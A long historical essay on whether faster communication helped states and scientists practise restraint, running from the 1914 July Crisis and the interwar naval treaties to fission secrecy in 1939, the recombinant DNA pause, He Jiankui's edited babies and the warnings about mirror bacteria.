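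Countries raced to mobilise because calling up millions of reservists and moving them by rail took days or weeks, and a country that started late might find an army at its border before its own was ready. Telegraphed orders started the process everywhere at once. On the evening of 29 July 1914, Tsar Nicholas cancelled a general mobilisation after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm. The next afternoon his ministers persuaded him to order it again. On 31 July Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising and gave France 18 hours to say whether it would remain neutral. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, and on 2 August it gave Belgium 12 hours to let the German army through.

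CircleID blames the First World War on diplomats who could not cope with the speed and volume of electronic messages. Steury disagrees, saying that speed "certainly was not the issue", since Vienna took more than three weeks to send its ultimatum. He thinks the hesitation of the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, helped bring on the war, and that faster communications could not make up for it.

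Steury is right about the first three weeks, but Nickles's argument fits the last week better. Vienna had ample time to reflect and used it to write terms that it expected Serbia to refuse. To slow its opponents' communications, it also held the ultimatum back until the French president and prime minister had left a state visit to St Petersburg and were at sea, where they could not easily consult their Russian allies.

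After the ultimatum was delivered, the other governments had very little time to act, and the telegraph made such short deadlines practical. In 1861 Lyons could choose when to present Britain's demand, and he delayed it at Seward's request. By 1914 governments managed the crisis hour by hour, and ambassadors had little freedom to delay.

How much this matters depends on why the war began, which historians still debate, as Reviews in History's *July Crisis* explains. If Germany planned the war, better-timed telegrams would have changed little. If diplomacy failed, as the historian T. G. Otte argues in the book under review, haste is one of the more plausible reasons.

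### Counting disputes

A few famous crises cannot show whether the telegraph made conflict more or less common. Cho (2023) tried to measure its effect in a doctoral dissertation at Seoul National University, *Nexus between Inter-state Communication Networks and International Conflicts*. He took pairs of states between 1849 and 1914 and found the year a telegraph line first connected them, directly or through other countries. He then counted their armed disputes, from threats to full wars, in periods of one to ten years before and after that year. He compared these pairs with others that had no link yet, weighted to resemble the linked pairs in distance, trade, alliances and past disputes.

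According to the abstract, the telegraph led to more armed conflict, but the main estimate does not support this. Before matching, pairs linked by telegraph seemed to have somewhat fewer disputes. After matching, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero in almost all of the ten periods. In the exceptions, linked pairs had fewer disputes, but those results depended on a few unusual cases.

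Cho did find a small rise, of just over 2 per cent, in minor disputes that stopped short of force in the periods of eight to ten years. He also found more disputes between what he calls hub and spoke states from the third year after connection. The hubs, Britain, the United States and Germany, controlled the flow of information, and the spokes depended on their lines. He reports that hubs won 102 of 127 conflicts, which he attributes to their ability to read or cut off a rival's messages.

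The hub results are weak evidence about the telegraph. The three hubs were among the strongest industrial powers in the world and would have won most of their wars even without it. Cho excludes France, which had an extensive network, because its army made little use of it, notably in the war it lost to Prussia. That comes close to choosing the hubs for their success. Britain may also have laid cables to places where it already expected to fight, in which case the causation runs the other way. Cho tests ten periods and several grades of dispute, so some results will look significant by chance. He also acknowledges that a connection in the 1840s was very different from one in 1900. His most reliable finding is therefore that a telegraph link did little, on average, to change how likely two states were to fight.

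Firmer evidence about public opinion exists, but it comes from domestic politics. *The Electric Telegraph, News Coverage, and Political Participation* traces the spread of American telegraph lines up to 1852 and finds that telegraphed news from Washington raised election turnout, especially in counties with a newspaper. It finds no sign that the news changed how congressmen voted. Faster news could evidently rouse the public without changing how its representatives voted, so Nickles's claim about belligerent crowds needs evidence that governments gave way to them.

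### What governments agreed to

The telegraph's clearest success was an agreement about the telegraph itself. At first, a message from France to the German states had to be carried across the border by hand. Prussia and Austria signed a treaty on their lines in 1849, and in 1865 twenty European states combined such treaties into the International Telegraph Union. *The Computer and the Telegraph* describes the union's common rules, regular conferences and permanent secretariat. Cho calls the union the first international organisation to have such a secretariat.

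The Union provides little evidence about collective restraint, however. Once a state's neighbours had agreed on a code and a way of dividing the fees, it gained nothing by using different ones, so it had no temptation to resist. Members gave up very little where security was at stake. The 1865 convention let each government stop any private telegram it considered dangerous to the state.

The Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 were a much harder test. Nicholas II called the first, which 26 states attended, to halt the growth of armaments. Russia proposed that governments freeze the size of their armies for five years and their naval budgets for three. The German delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, replied that a country's strength also depended on its railways, its schools and the length of military service. The conference settled for a resolution that limits on military spending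 would be desirable. In 1907, delegates from 44 states only reaffirmed that resolution.

They did agree on some narrower limits. In 1899 most of them banned expanding bullets, shells designed only to spread poison gas and, for five years, the dropping of explosives from balloons. They also set up a permanent court of arbitration, the one Nicholas had in mind in July 1914. The gas ban covered only shells, and Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915.

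The telegraph seems to have mattered little to any of this. It let delegates cable home for instructions and newspapers follow the debates, but it could not remove the obstacles to a freeze. Each government doubted that its rivals' forces could be fairly compared with its own, and nobody proposed a serious way of checking.

States also did not accept Buchanan's idea that cables should remain neutral in wartime. An 1884 convention to protect undersea cables expressly left countries at war free to do as they liked. The 1907 conference gave some protection to cables between occupied territory and neutral countries, except in cases of absolute necessity. By 1913 Britain controlled about 330,000 of the world's 539,000 kilometres of undersea cable. It cut Germany's cables within hours of entering the war in August 1914.

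Germany then had to send its messages over other countries' lines. The United States let it use the State Department's service for peace negotiations. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used that service to tell his ambassador in Washington of an offer to Mexico, which could join Germany and recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona if the United States entered the war. The message passed over British-controlled cables, and British naval intelligence deciphered it. Admiral Reginald Hall arranged for the Americans to see it without revealing that he was also reading their diplomatic traffic.

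Newspapers published the telegram on 1 March. Some Americans called it a forgery until Zimmermann admitted that it was genuine, and the United States declared war in April. Steury notes that Germany's return to unrestricted submarine warfare in February would very probably have brought the Americans in anyway. But the telegram was more convincing than any public statement of German intentions could have been, because Germany had tried to keep it secret. Buchanan had expected trustworthy news to keep nations at peace, but this news helped bring a neutral country into the war.

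## Naval treaties and radio between the world wars

When Guglielmo Marconi predicted in 1912 that wireless would make war ridiculous, he was talking mainly about power, though people usually remember the prediction as a hope about communication. In the interview, which Narodny (1912) wrote up in *Marconi's Plans for the World*, he expected governments to own huge generating stations at places like Niagara and send energy through the air to mills, homes and fields. He did not explain why this would end war, and he thought some of the waves might serve military purposes.

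Wireless never carried power on that scale, but by the 1920s radio broadcasts reached millions of people. In the same decade the naval powers agreed on the first effective limits on major weapons.

### Counting battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading for an expensive race in battleships. At a conference in Washington in the winter of 1921–22, they agreed with France and Italy to cap their capital ships, the largest class of warship. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The American, British and Japanese limits were in the ratio 5:5:3. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons.

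The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did not need them, and quote officials of the time who thought the same. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and reporters could see them. In 1921 a British official wrote that "it would not be long" before the Admiralty, which ran the navy, heard of a new battleship. France's delegation said that nobody could lay down a ship "without the world knowing it". A country could catch a rival cheating long before the rival's ship was finished, and start building in reply.

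New technology had little to do with the naval treaties. Governments could have counted each other's battleships just as easily in 1907, when the second Hague conference failed to limit them. By 1921 they had more reason to want limits, because they had just paid for a world war.

### Reading Japan's instructions

David Hatch observes in his introduction to Ferris (2016), *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, that radio increased the number of messages governments sent and made them easier for outsiders to intercept. Conferences were a particularly good opportunity for interception because the host controlled the telegraph lines that visiting delegates used.

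At Washington the Americans offered Japan 60 per cent of their own tonnage. Japan's delegates asked for 70 per cent, which its admirals believed they needed to have a chance in a war with the United States. A codebreaking office in New York under Herbert Yardley was reading the delegates' instructions. It deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months, according to the U.S. Army. At the end of November Tokyo told its delegates to fall back to 65 per cent if necessary. As a last resort they could accept 60 per cent, if the powers agreed not to strengthen their Pacific bases. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, held out for 60 per cent and got it. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, credits Yardley's office with this success.

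A government may bluff its rivals, as Fearon's theory predicts, but it has no reason to mislead its own negotiators in a secret telegram. Hughes therefore knew that he could stand firm without breaking up the talks. That knowledge made a treaty more likely, but it probably affected the terms more. Without it, he might have settled for 65 per cent, and Japan would still have had good reasons to sign.

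Webster writes in *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930* that moderates in Tokyo accepted the lower ratio to improve relations with Washington and avoid a ruinous naval race. Other Japanese officers resented it for years. The treaty also did not limit the number of smaller warships, so the navies began competing to build cruisers instead, and a conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to stop them.

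The naval powers tried again in London in January 1930. By then the Americans had closed Yardley's office, but British codebreakers deciphered 397 of the delegations' messages. They could read almost all the Japanese traffic and some of the American, but got less from the French and Italians, who sent many of their most important messages by diplomatic bag.

One of the Japanese cables shows the limits of codebreaking. On 8 February Rear Admiral Hori Teikichi wrote from Tokyo that the American proposals must be considered an insult, and that if the other side conceded nothing, Japan's best plan would be to steer the talks towards failure. A British reader could easily have concluded that the Japanese navy did not want a treaty, but Hori was a well-known supporter of naval limits. Peter Mauch, whose commentary accompanies Webster's, infers that Hori's side needed concessions to overcome colleagues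 who insisted on 70 per cent. The British did not decipher the cable until 14 March, and by then the American and Japanese negotiators had reached a compromise.

The delegates recommended that compromise to Tokyo in a cable of 14 March, which the British read within five days. The Americans, they wrote, had "practically recognised" an overall ratio of 70 per cent while protecting themselves from the charge of surrender. The final treaty came very close to that figure:

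| Type of ship | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (8-inch guns) | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers (6-inch guns) | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All four types | 526,200 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

The Japanese cabinet accepted on 1 April. The British had known for almost two weeks that Japan's own negotiators wanted to settle, so they had little reason to offer more. John Ferris, who also comments on the cables, says that intelligence usually gives diplomats "first-rate information on third-rate issues". He thinks it is more useful in bargaining, when every party must act on the same questions.

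Interception may have made later agreements harder. Japan's naval general staff never accepted the London treaty and accused the government of usurping its right of command. In November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the following year. In 1931 Yardley published a memoir that revealed his office's codebreaking in 1921. The book sold well in Japan, and it must have helped the officers who said the Western powers had cheated their country. But those officers had opposed the 60 per cent ratio since 1922, long before they knew about the codebreaking. The decrypts did harm mainly by helping Hughes win terms that Japanese moderates then struggled to defend.

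### How the naval treaties ended

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits in both treaties expired at the end of 1936. Coe and Vaynman blame the collapse on political changes in Japan and Germany. Better monitoring would not have saved the treaties, because Japan left openly, with two years' notice.

Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, finds that arms agreements between rivals usually preserve the existing balance of forces. Only seven of the 29 European agreements he studied changed it. The Washington treaty also fixed a ranking of navies, and by 1934 Japan was no longer willing to stay in third place. In 1935 Britain accepted a change in the balance by agreeing that Germany could build a fleet 35 per cent the size of the British one.

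Some states also cheated, mostly on the weight of their ships. The Admiralty admitted in 1932 that it could not detect small excesses without inspections, but it expected to notice large ones easily. In 1936 the Italian cruiser Gorizia put in to Gibraltar for repairs, and the British found that she was well over the limit of 10,000 tons. Germany declared its battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons and built her at more than 41,000. The Admiralty had been too confident, because spies outside a dockyard could count ships but not weigh them. Still, a few overweight ships upset the balance less than a few secret ones would have. The treaties held back the building of large warships for more than a decade.

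### Aircraft, armies and the Geneva conference

The powers also discussed limits on aircraft and armies, but agreed on none. Factories that made airliners could soon make bombers, and British officials wrote of "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation". A country with conscription could expand its army quickly from trained civilians. The British thought they had to count German men of military age as potential soldiers. Spies could estimate how many aircraft an air force had, but not how many more its factories could build in a war.

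Inspectors could have seen much more. In the 1920s Allied inspectors supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and British and French officials agreed that the inspections worked. But Germany had lost the war and had to admit the inspectors.

The question of inspections became urgent at the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932, with delegates from about 60 countries. France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained the weaker power. Britain refused. That year the Admiralty explained that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against a German attack. At a ministerial meeting in June 1933, one speaker warned that inspectors would show France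 that this promise was "of no use at all". The Americans similarly worried that inspections might show Japan how weakly the Philippines were defended.

Coe and Vaynman treat this as a clear case of the transparency–security trade-off, and the documents support them. But in their model, an inspecting state uses what it learns to attack or out-arm the other, whereas British ministers feared that a friend would stop relying on Britain. Britain could have removed that fear by restocking, but it did not want to pay for it.

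Germany also demanded equal rights in armaments while France wanted to stay ahead, a dispute that inspections could not have settled. The chances of a deal fell further after Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. Germany left the conference that October, and the talks petered out in 1934. British resistance to inspections probably did the most damage in 1932, when a German government might still have accepted limits.

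Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers could have avoided inspections by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, since a car factory is easier to spot than a tank hidden among cars. No government would have given up that much of its economy.

### Radio and the Nazi vote

Hitler's government soon used radio at home on a scale new to Germany. Propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels said in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues tested this claim in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015).

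Control of German radio passed from the democratic governments to the Nazis during the period, which made the test possible. Until 1929 radio carried almost no politics. The democratic governments then began to broadcast pro-government speeches and news, and kept the Nazis off the air almost entirely. On 30 January 1933 Hitler became chancellor and took over the stations. Nazi officials spoke on the radio 28 times in the five weeks before the election of 5 March, compared with four times in the previous decade.

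The researchers used the location and power of every transmitter to estimate radio reception in each of 958 districts. They compared changes in the Nazi vote between districts with good and poor reception. In the election of September 1930, when radio favoured the government, the Nazis gained less where reception was better. The researchers estimate that without radio the party would have won 22.3 per cent of the national vote instead of 18.2 per cent. In March 1933 the effect reversed, and radio accounted for about 2.9 points of the Nazis' 43.9 per cent, roughly a quarter of their gain since the previous November.

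Engineers had put transmitters near big cities, so districts with good reception differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers largely address this problem by following the same districts over time and showing that radio had no apparent effect on votes before it carried politics. The 1933 result is less certain because the Nazis were also arresting opponents and breaking up meetings during those weeks, and may have done so more in and around the cities, where reception was best.

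Goebbels still exaggerated radio's role. President Paul von Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor after a political deal, when the Nazi vote had just fallen to 33.1 per cent and radio was still hurting the party. The 2.9 points mattered in March, when the Nazis and their Nationalist allies together won only about 52 per cent.

Adena and colleagues also found that Nazi radio worked best on people who already agreed with it and could put others off. They studied deportations of Jews before 1942, which mostly followed denunciations by neighbours, and anti-Semitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. Radio increased both in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, which the researchers traced back as far as the pogroms of 1348–50, but reduced both where there was little such history.

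### A treaty on broadcasting

In September 1936, delegates from 28 countries signed a League of Nations convention on using broadcasting "in the cause of peace". Its members promised to stop any broadcast from their territory that incited people abroad to disorder or war, or that harmed international understanding with statements the broadcaster knew, or should have known, to be false. They also had to correct errors quickly and check their news with special care in a crisis. These duties covered private stations as well as state ones.

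Monitoring cost almost nothing because anyone with a receiver could hear a violation as it happened, and there were no secrets for inspectors to expose. If poor information were the main obstacle to restraint, this treaty should have been one of the easiest to make work.

The League of Nations broadcasting convention failed because the countries that mattered most stayed out. Germany, Japan and the United States did not sign. Italy had played a prominent part in the negotiations but withdrew its delegation the day before the signing, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936). The Soviet Union signed with reservations, and a British minister confirmed in 1938 that it had not ratified the convention (Hansard). Belgium reserved any right it had to jam improper broadcasts, and Spain reserved the right to stop hostile propaganda by all possible means. Members could take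 a dispute to arbitration or to the international court at The Hague, but the convention set no penalties.

The convention came into force in April 1938. It did not bind Germany, which was not a member, and that summer German radio campaigned against Czechoslovakia. War broke out in September 1939.

The convention remained in force after the League dissolved, and the Soviet Union finally ratified it in the early 1980s. Several Soviet allies joined at about the same time, while the Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain were leaving. France explained that its new broadcasting law, which had ended the state's monopoly, did not seem compatible with the convention.

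## Scientists who tried to halt their own research, from uranium to mirror bacteria

The 1936 broadcasting convention needed governments to agree, and the ones that mattered most stayed out. Scientists have sometimes tried to restrain their own research without waiting for governments. A new field may contain only a few dozen people, who know one another and read the same journals. If better communication makes restraint easier, it should do so in such a field.

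### Szilard's cables, 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for England, began to think about nuclear energy in 1933. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, those could strike two more atoms, and the chain reaction might power a city or destroy one. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs from letters and interviews how Szilard tried to control the idea. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other. His British colleagues thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind.

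In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that German chemists had split the uranium atom. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for the worst.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was the most likely to find out whether fission released neutrons. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling him that nobody should publish if it did. In the letter itself he was vaguer, writing that steps might be needed and promising to cable if American physicists agreed on any. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie that he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was working on fission, and did not mention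 secrecy. No cable came. The French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission did release neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had just made the same discovery. They sent their papers to the Physical Review on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, argued for withholding the papers. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to delay publication. When the French note appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

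On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and a friend of Joliot-Curie's colleague Hans Halban, cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, which would prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, two prominent British physicists, promptly promised support. A group in Washington agreed to withhold its results. Niels Bohr doubted that the work could be kept secret, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait.

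The French replied on about 5 April that the plan was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had learned that an American news service had already announced the Washington group's discovery of neutrons. Szilard cabled back the next day that those neutrons were a harmless side effect and that the Washington group was cooperating. Joliot-Curie answered that he thought it best to publish now. On 22 April Nature printed his group's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, above the true figure of about 2.5. The Columbia group published too.

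### What the cables could not carry

The mistaken news report cannot have been the main reason for the refusal, since Szilard corrected it within a day and the answer stayed the same. Joliot-Curie and his colleagues later recalled other reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The group expected nuclear power long before any bomb, and feared that it would not get money for reactors unless it published first. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands, or that everyone would keep to a pact that only two refugees seemed to be promoting.

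Better messages might have removed that last doubt. By early April several of the best-known physicists in the world had agreed to the plan, but the French did not know this. Weart thinks they would have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. The French also overestimated the competition. Fermi had told them that everyone was interested in fission, but only Columbia was running a similar experiment. The telegraph let Szilard's friends assemble a coalition across the Atlantic in about a week, which would have been impossible by ship. But a short cable from someone on the fringes of the field could not show how many others supported the plan. This case fits well with the laboratory finding that written messages build much less cooperation than meetings.

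Assurance would not have settled everything, because the French wanted to be first. The plan protected their scientific credit but not their chance of a grant. Szilard argued that Joliot-Curie would eventually have to agree if the Americans withheld their results, because they could read his work but he could not read theirs. That threat would have taken months to work.

The French paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to warn their governments about fission. Weart says that Szilard's effort very nearly succeeded and "failed disastrously". He may overstate what secrecy could have achieved, because fission was a German discovery and German physicists could probably soon have counted the neutrons themselves. The plan was also only partly an attempt at collective restraint, since Szilard wanted Germany to fall behind and asked his friends to stop publishing but continue their research.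 He and Albert Einstein soon helped persuade the American government to set up a committee on uranium.

### The silence in the journals

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in neutral America kept publishing. The US government's uranium committee did almost nothing about it. In April 1940 an admiral attending one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

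Szilard had already begun by asking the Physical Review not to print his long paper on reactors. He then asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing them in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to keep it secret. German physicists later mismeasured carbon's absorption, rejected it and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Germany's project also lacked money and people, so a correct figure might not have been enough.

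Persuading authors one at a time did not keep every sensitive result out of print. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to hold back a paper that described, without his realising it, the easiest route to a bomb. He predicted that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element, later named plutonium, which would also undergo fission. On 15 June the Physical Review printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of that process without seeing its connection with fission.

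Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin closed the gaps by writing to journal editors. He asked them to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired, which would publish the harmless ones and hold back the rest. The withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. Breit's letters succeeded where Szilard's cables had failed, partly because he belonged to an official scientific body and partly because France was collapsing. Ernest Lawrence, who headed the Berkeley laboratory, told him that six months earlier he would have opposed any such plan. Nearly all important American physics papers also went through one editor's office, so Breit did not need to persuade every physicist.

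The censorship itself made a Soviet physicist suspicious. Georgy Flerov had discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits on its own. Two years later, as a lieutenant in the Red Army, he got hold of recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had vanished. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biographical notice, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly building a bomb and wrote to Stalin. The bookseller Ptak quotes a similar recollection from Igor Golovin, a Soviet colleague, who said the lack of any American response to the 1940 discovery had helped convince the Soviets.

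Flerov's inference was correct, but it was only one influence on Stalin. According to notes on an archived letter from Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, the small programme that began in late 1942 or early 1943 resulted from both pressure from Soviet scientists and intelligence reports on the Anglo-American work. Spies could supply far more detail than missing articles could. Open publication had also helped the Soviets. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) urged military work on atomic energy and relied on research papers published mostly abroad. By the time the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, the Soviet project was about three years old.

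### The pause on recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, which then copied it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents. In 1971 Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned him to object, and Berg put the experiment off.

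Others soon shared Pollack's worry. In April 1974, Berg met seven colleagues at MIT, including James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Science printed their open letter on 26 July, and Time's *Doomsday* adds that Nature carried it too. The letter asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that used DNA from animal tumour viruses or that might make bacteria more poisonous or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that the pause was "universally observed".

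That claim can only apply to laboratories that published their work. The Soviet Union was then building up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons organisation that later used genetic engineering. Nobody outside could have known whether its laboratories paused.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with lawyers and journalists present. They decided that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. Some participants, including Watson, objected strongly to the rules. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. The voluntary pause had lasted seven months by the time of Asilomar and almost two years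 by the time the guidelines came out. The institutes relaxed the guidelines in later years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

Several things made this easier than the uranium case. No war was coming, and the biologists did not think a rival country would gain anything by going ahead. The letter covered only some experiments and promised a conference to review them, so researchers gave up much less than they would have under an indefinite ban. An accident would also have infected the researchers first, so even selfish ones had a reason to be careful.

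Academic biologists also had little to gain from breaking the 1974 moratorium, because they benefited from an experiment mainly by publishing it, and publishing would have exposed the breach. In 1939, by contrast, Szilard wanted to prevent publication itself, so the French group gained credit for its work by refusing his request. Communication helped in 1974 mainly because a letter in the leading journals, signed by well-known scientists, reached nearly everyone in the field at once.

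### A breach in a connected field, 2018

In 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies of science held a summit in Washington on editing human genes. Its organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had shown it was safe and society broadly agreed to it. Chinese guidelines from 2003 also forbade implanting research embryos. But researchers elsewhere had no way to check on each other and no agreed penalty for violations.

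On 25 November 2018, MIT Technology Review revealed, partly from documents in a public Chinese trial registry, that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, was recruiting couples to have gene-edited babies. He then announced on YouTube that twin girls had already been born. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The fathers in his trial had the virus and the mothers did not, but clinics could already prevent infection in such cases by washing the sperm, so the editing gave the children very little benefit for the risk.

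Communication had not failed, since he had discussed his plans with several American scientists. The Associated Press later reported that he had emailed one of them, a Nobel laureate, that April about a pregnancy. The laureate disapproved, but none of the scientists went public, and the field had no body responsible for hearing such reports. In 2021 a World Health Organization (WHO) committee recommended creating a channel for them.

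He also expected praise, but when he presented the work at a second summit in Hong Kong three days after the news broke, he met widespread condemnation. The 1974 pause had been protected because anyone who broke it would have to publish the work. That did not deter someone who thought his colleagues would admire him once they saw the result. In December 2019, too late to prevent the births, a Chinese court found that he had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison.

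### The warning against mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and use right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would reverse every such molecule. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes researchers' fear that one could spread through people, animals, crops and soil. Immune systems, most antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria might fail to stop it because they have to fit molecules of the usual handedness.

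In *Opening remarks* to an American workshop, Smith (2025) recalled that a letter in Science had raised the danger of mirror life in 1992 and that Wired had mentioned it in 2010. Neither warning had much effect. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, by Stephen Ornes, describes a February 2019 meeting at which some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for bold projects that the US National Science Foundation might fund. They considered making mirror bacteria a strong candidate. The foundation gave $4 million that year to a group that aimed to build mirror cells (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Chinese and European public funders also supported related work.

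The reassessment began when someone on the biosecurity staff of Open Philanthropy, a private funder, suggested looking into mirror life. Ornes writes that the foundation began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT in 2019 to study biosecurity risks, including this one. Worried scientists then discussed the danger in small private meetings. On 12 December 2024, 38 of them from nine countries published a warning in Science, along with a 299-page technical report. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and they asked other scientists to look for errors in their reasoning. One author, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked on making mirror life. Unlike Szilard's cable, which came from outside the French group, this warning came from people who were giving up their own project.

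Some biologists are unconvinced, including Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he expects mirror bacteria to compete badly with ordinary ones and doubts the value of raising an alarm so early. Ireland reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work, but that the evidence that the bacteria would evade immune systems is weaker. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants to test immune reactions using mirror molecules, without making an organism.

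Many bodies have since endorsed the warning. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had backed a call for ways to prevent mirror life, according to Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, and several American funders said they would not pay for attempts to create it. In February 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly stated that "such organisms should never be created" (NTI, 2026). The next month, the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers published a brief whose proposals, as summarised by United Nations University, include a global forum to agree on "red lines". The British government has promised to work on the risk, including in international talks, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a biosecurity newsletter.

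These statements do not bind any laboratory. In February 2026 Fady was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not yet declared a moratorium even on research that aims directly at mirror life. Deciding what else to restrict is harder. Drug makers want mirror proteins because the body breaks them down slowly, and a mirror ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins, would make them much easier to produce. It would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Fady would rather nobody built the ribosome, but could accept it if nobody then put it into a cell. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from the Geneva foundation GESDA, describes a panel where Gérard Escher, one of the foundation's advisers, argued for a few narrow red lines instead of a framework covering every danger.

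The public has hardly been involved. The bioethicist Laurie Zoloth told Zadeh that she had expected an outcry after the 2024 warning and that none came. Researchers and funders responded anyway. Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* reports that its contributors know of no scientist who still aims to create mirror life.

### Why some of these efforts worked better than others

| | Who had to hold back | Could others see the work? | Military value | Cost of waiting |
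|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chain reactions, 1939** | A handful of laboratories, mainly in New York and Paris | Only when the researchers published | Very high, with war approaching | Scientific credit and money for reactors |
| **Recombinant DNA, 1974** | Perhaps dozens of laboratories | Mostly, because academic biologists had to publish to benefit | Low in the biologists' eyes, though not in Moscow's | Months of delay to some experiments |
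| **Edited babies, 2018** | Any team with gene-editing skills and access to a fertility clinic | Not reliably, though some colleagues knew | None | Almost none for the patients |
| **Mirror bacteria, since 2024** | Few laboratories now, probably more later | Mostly, while the work needs large public grants | Doubtful, since a weapon could also infect its user | Low for the organism, higher for mirror ribosomes |

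The uranium plan involved the fewest parties and still failed, while the much larger group of biologists kept to its pause. Military value separates the two cases more clearly than the number of parties does, although it both helped and hindered restraint. Fear of Germany made American physicists willing to censor themselves in 1940, but it also ruled out any deal with German physicists. Where rival states expect a decisive weapon, as many now do from advanced AI, scientists may find it easier to keep secrets within an alliance than to agree on restraint with rivals.

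Faster communication does not explain the differences either. Ordinary letters worked in 1940, a year after cables had failed. In 2018 researchers could reach each other instantly, and the breach happened anyway. The more successful efforts controlled something that researchers needed, which was journal publication in Breit's case and grants in the case of the National Institutes of Health. He Jiankui got around the corresponding check by forging his ethics papers.

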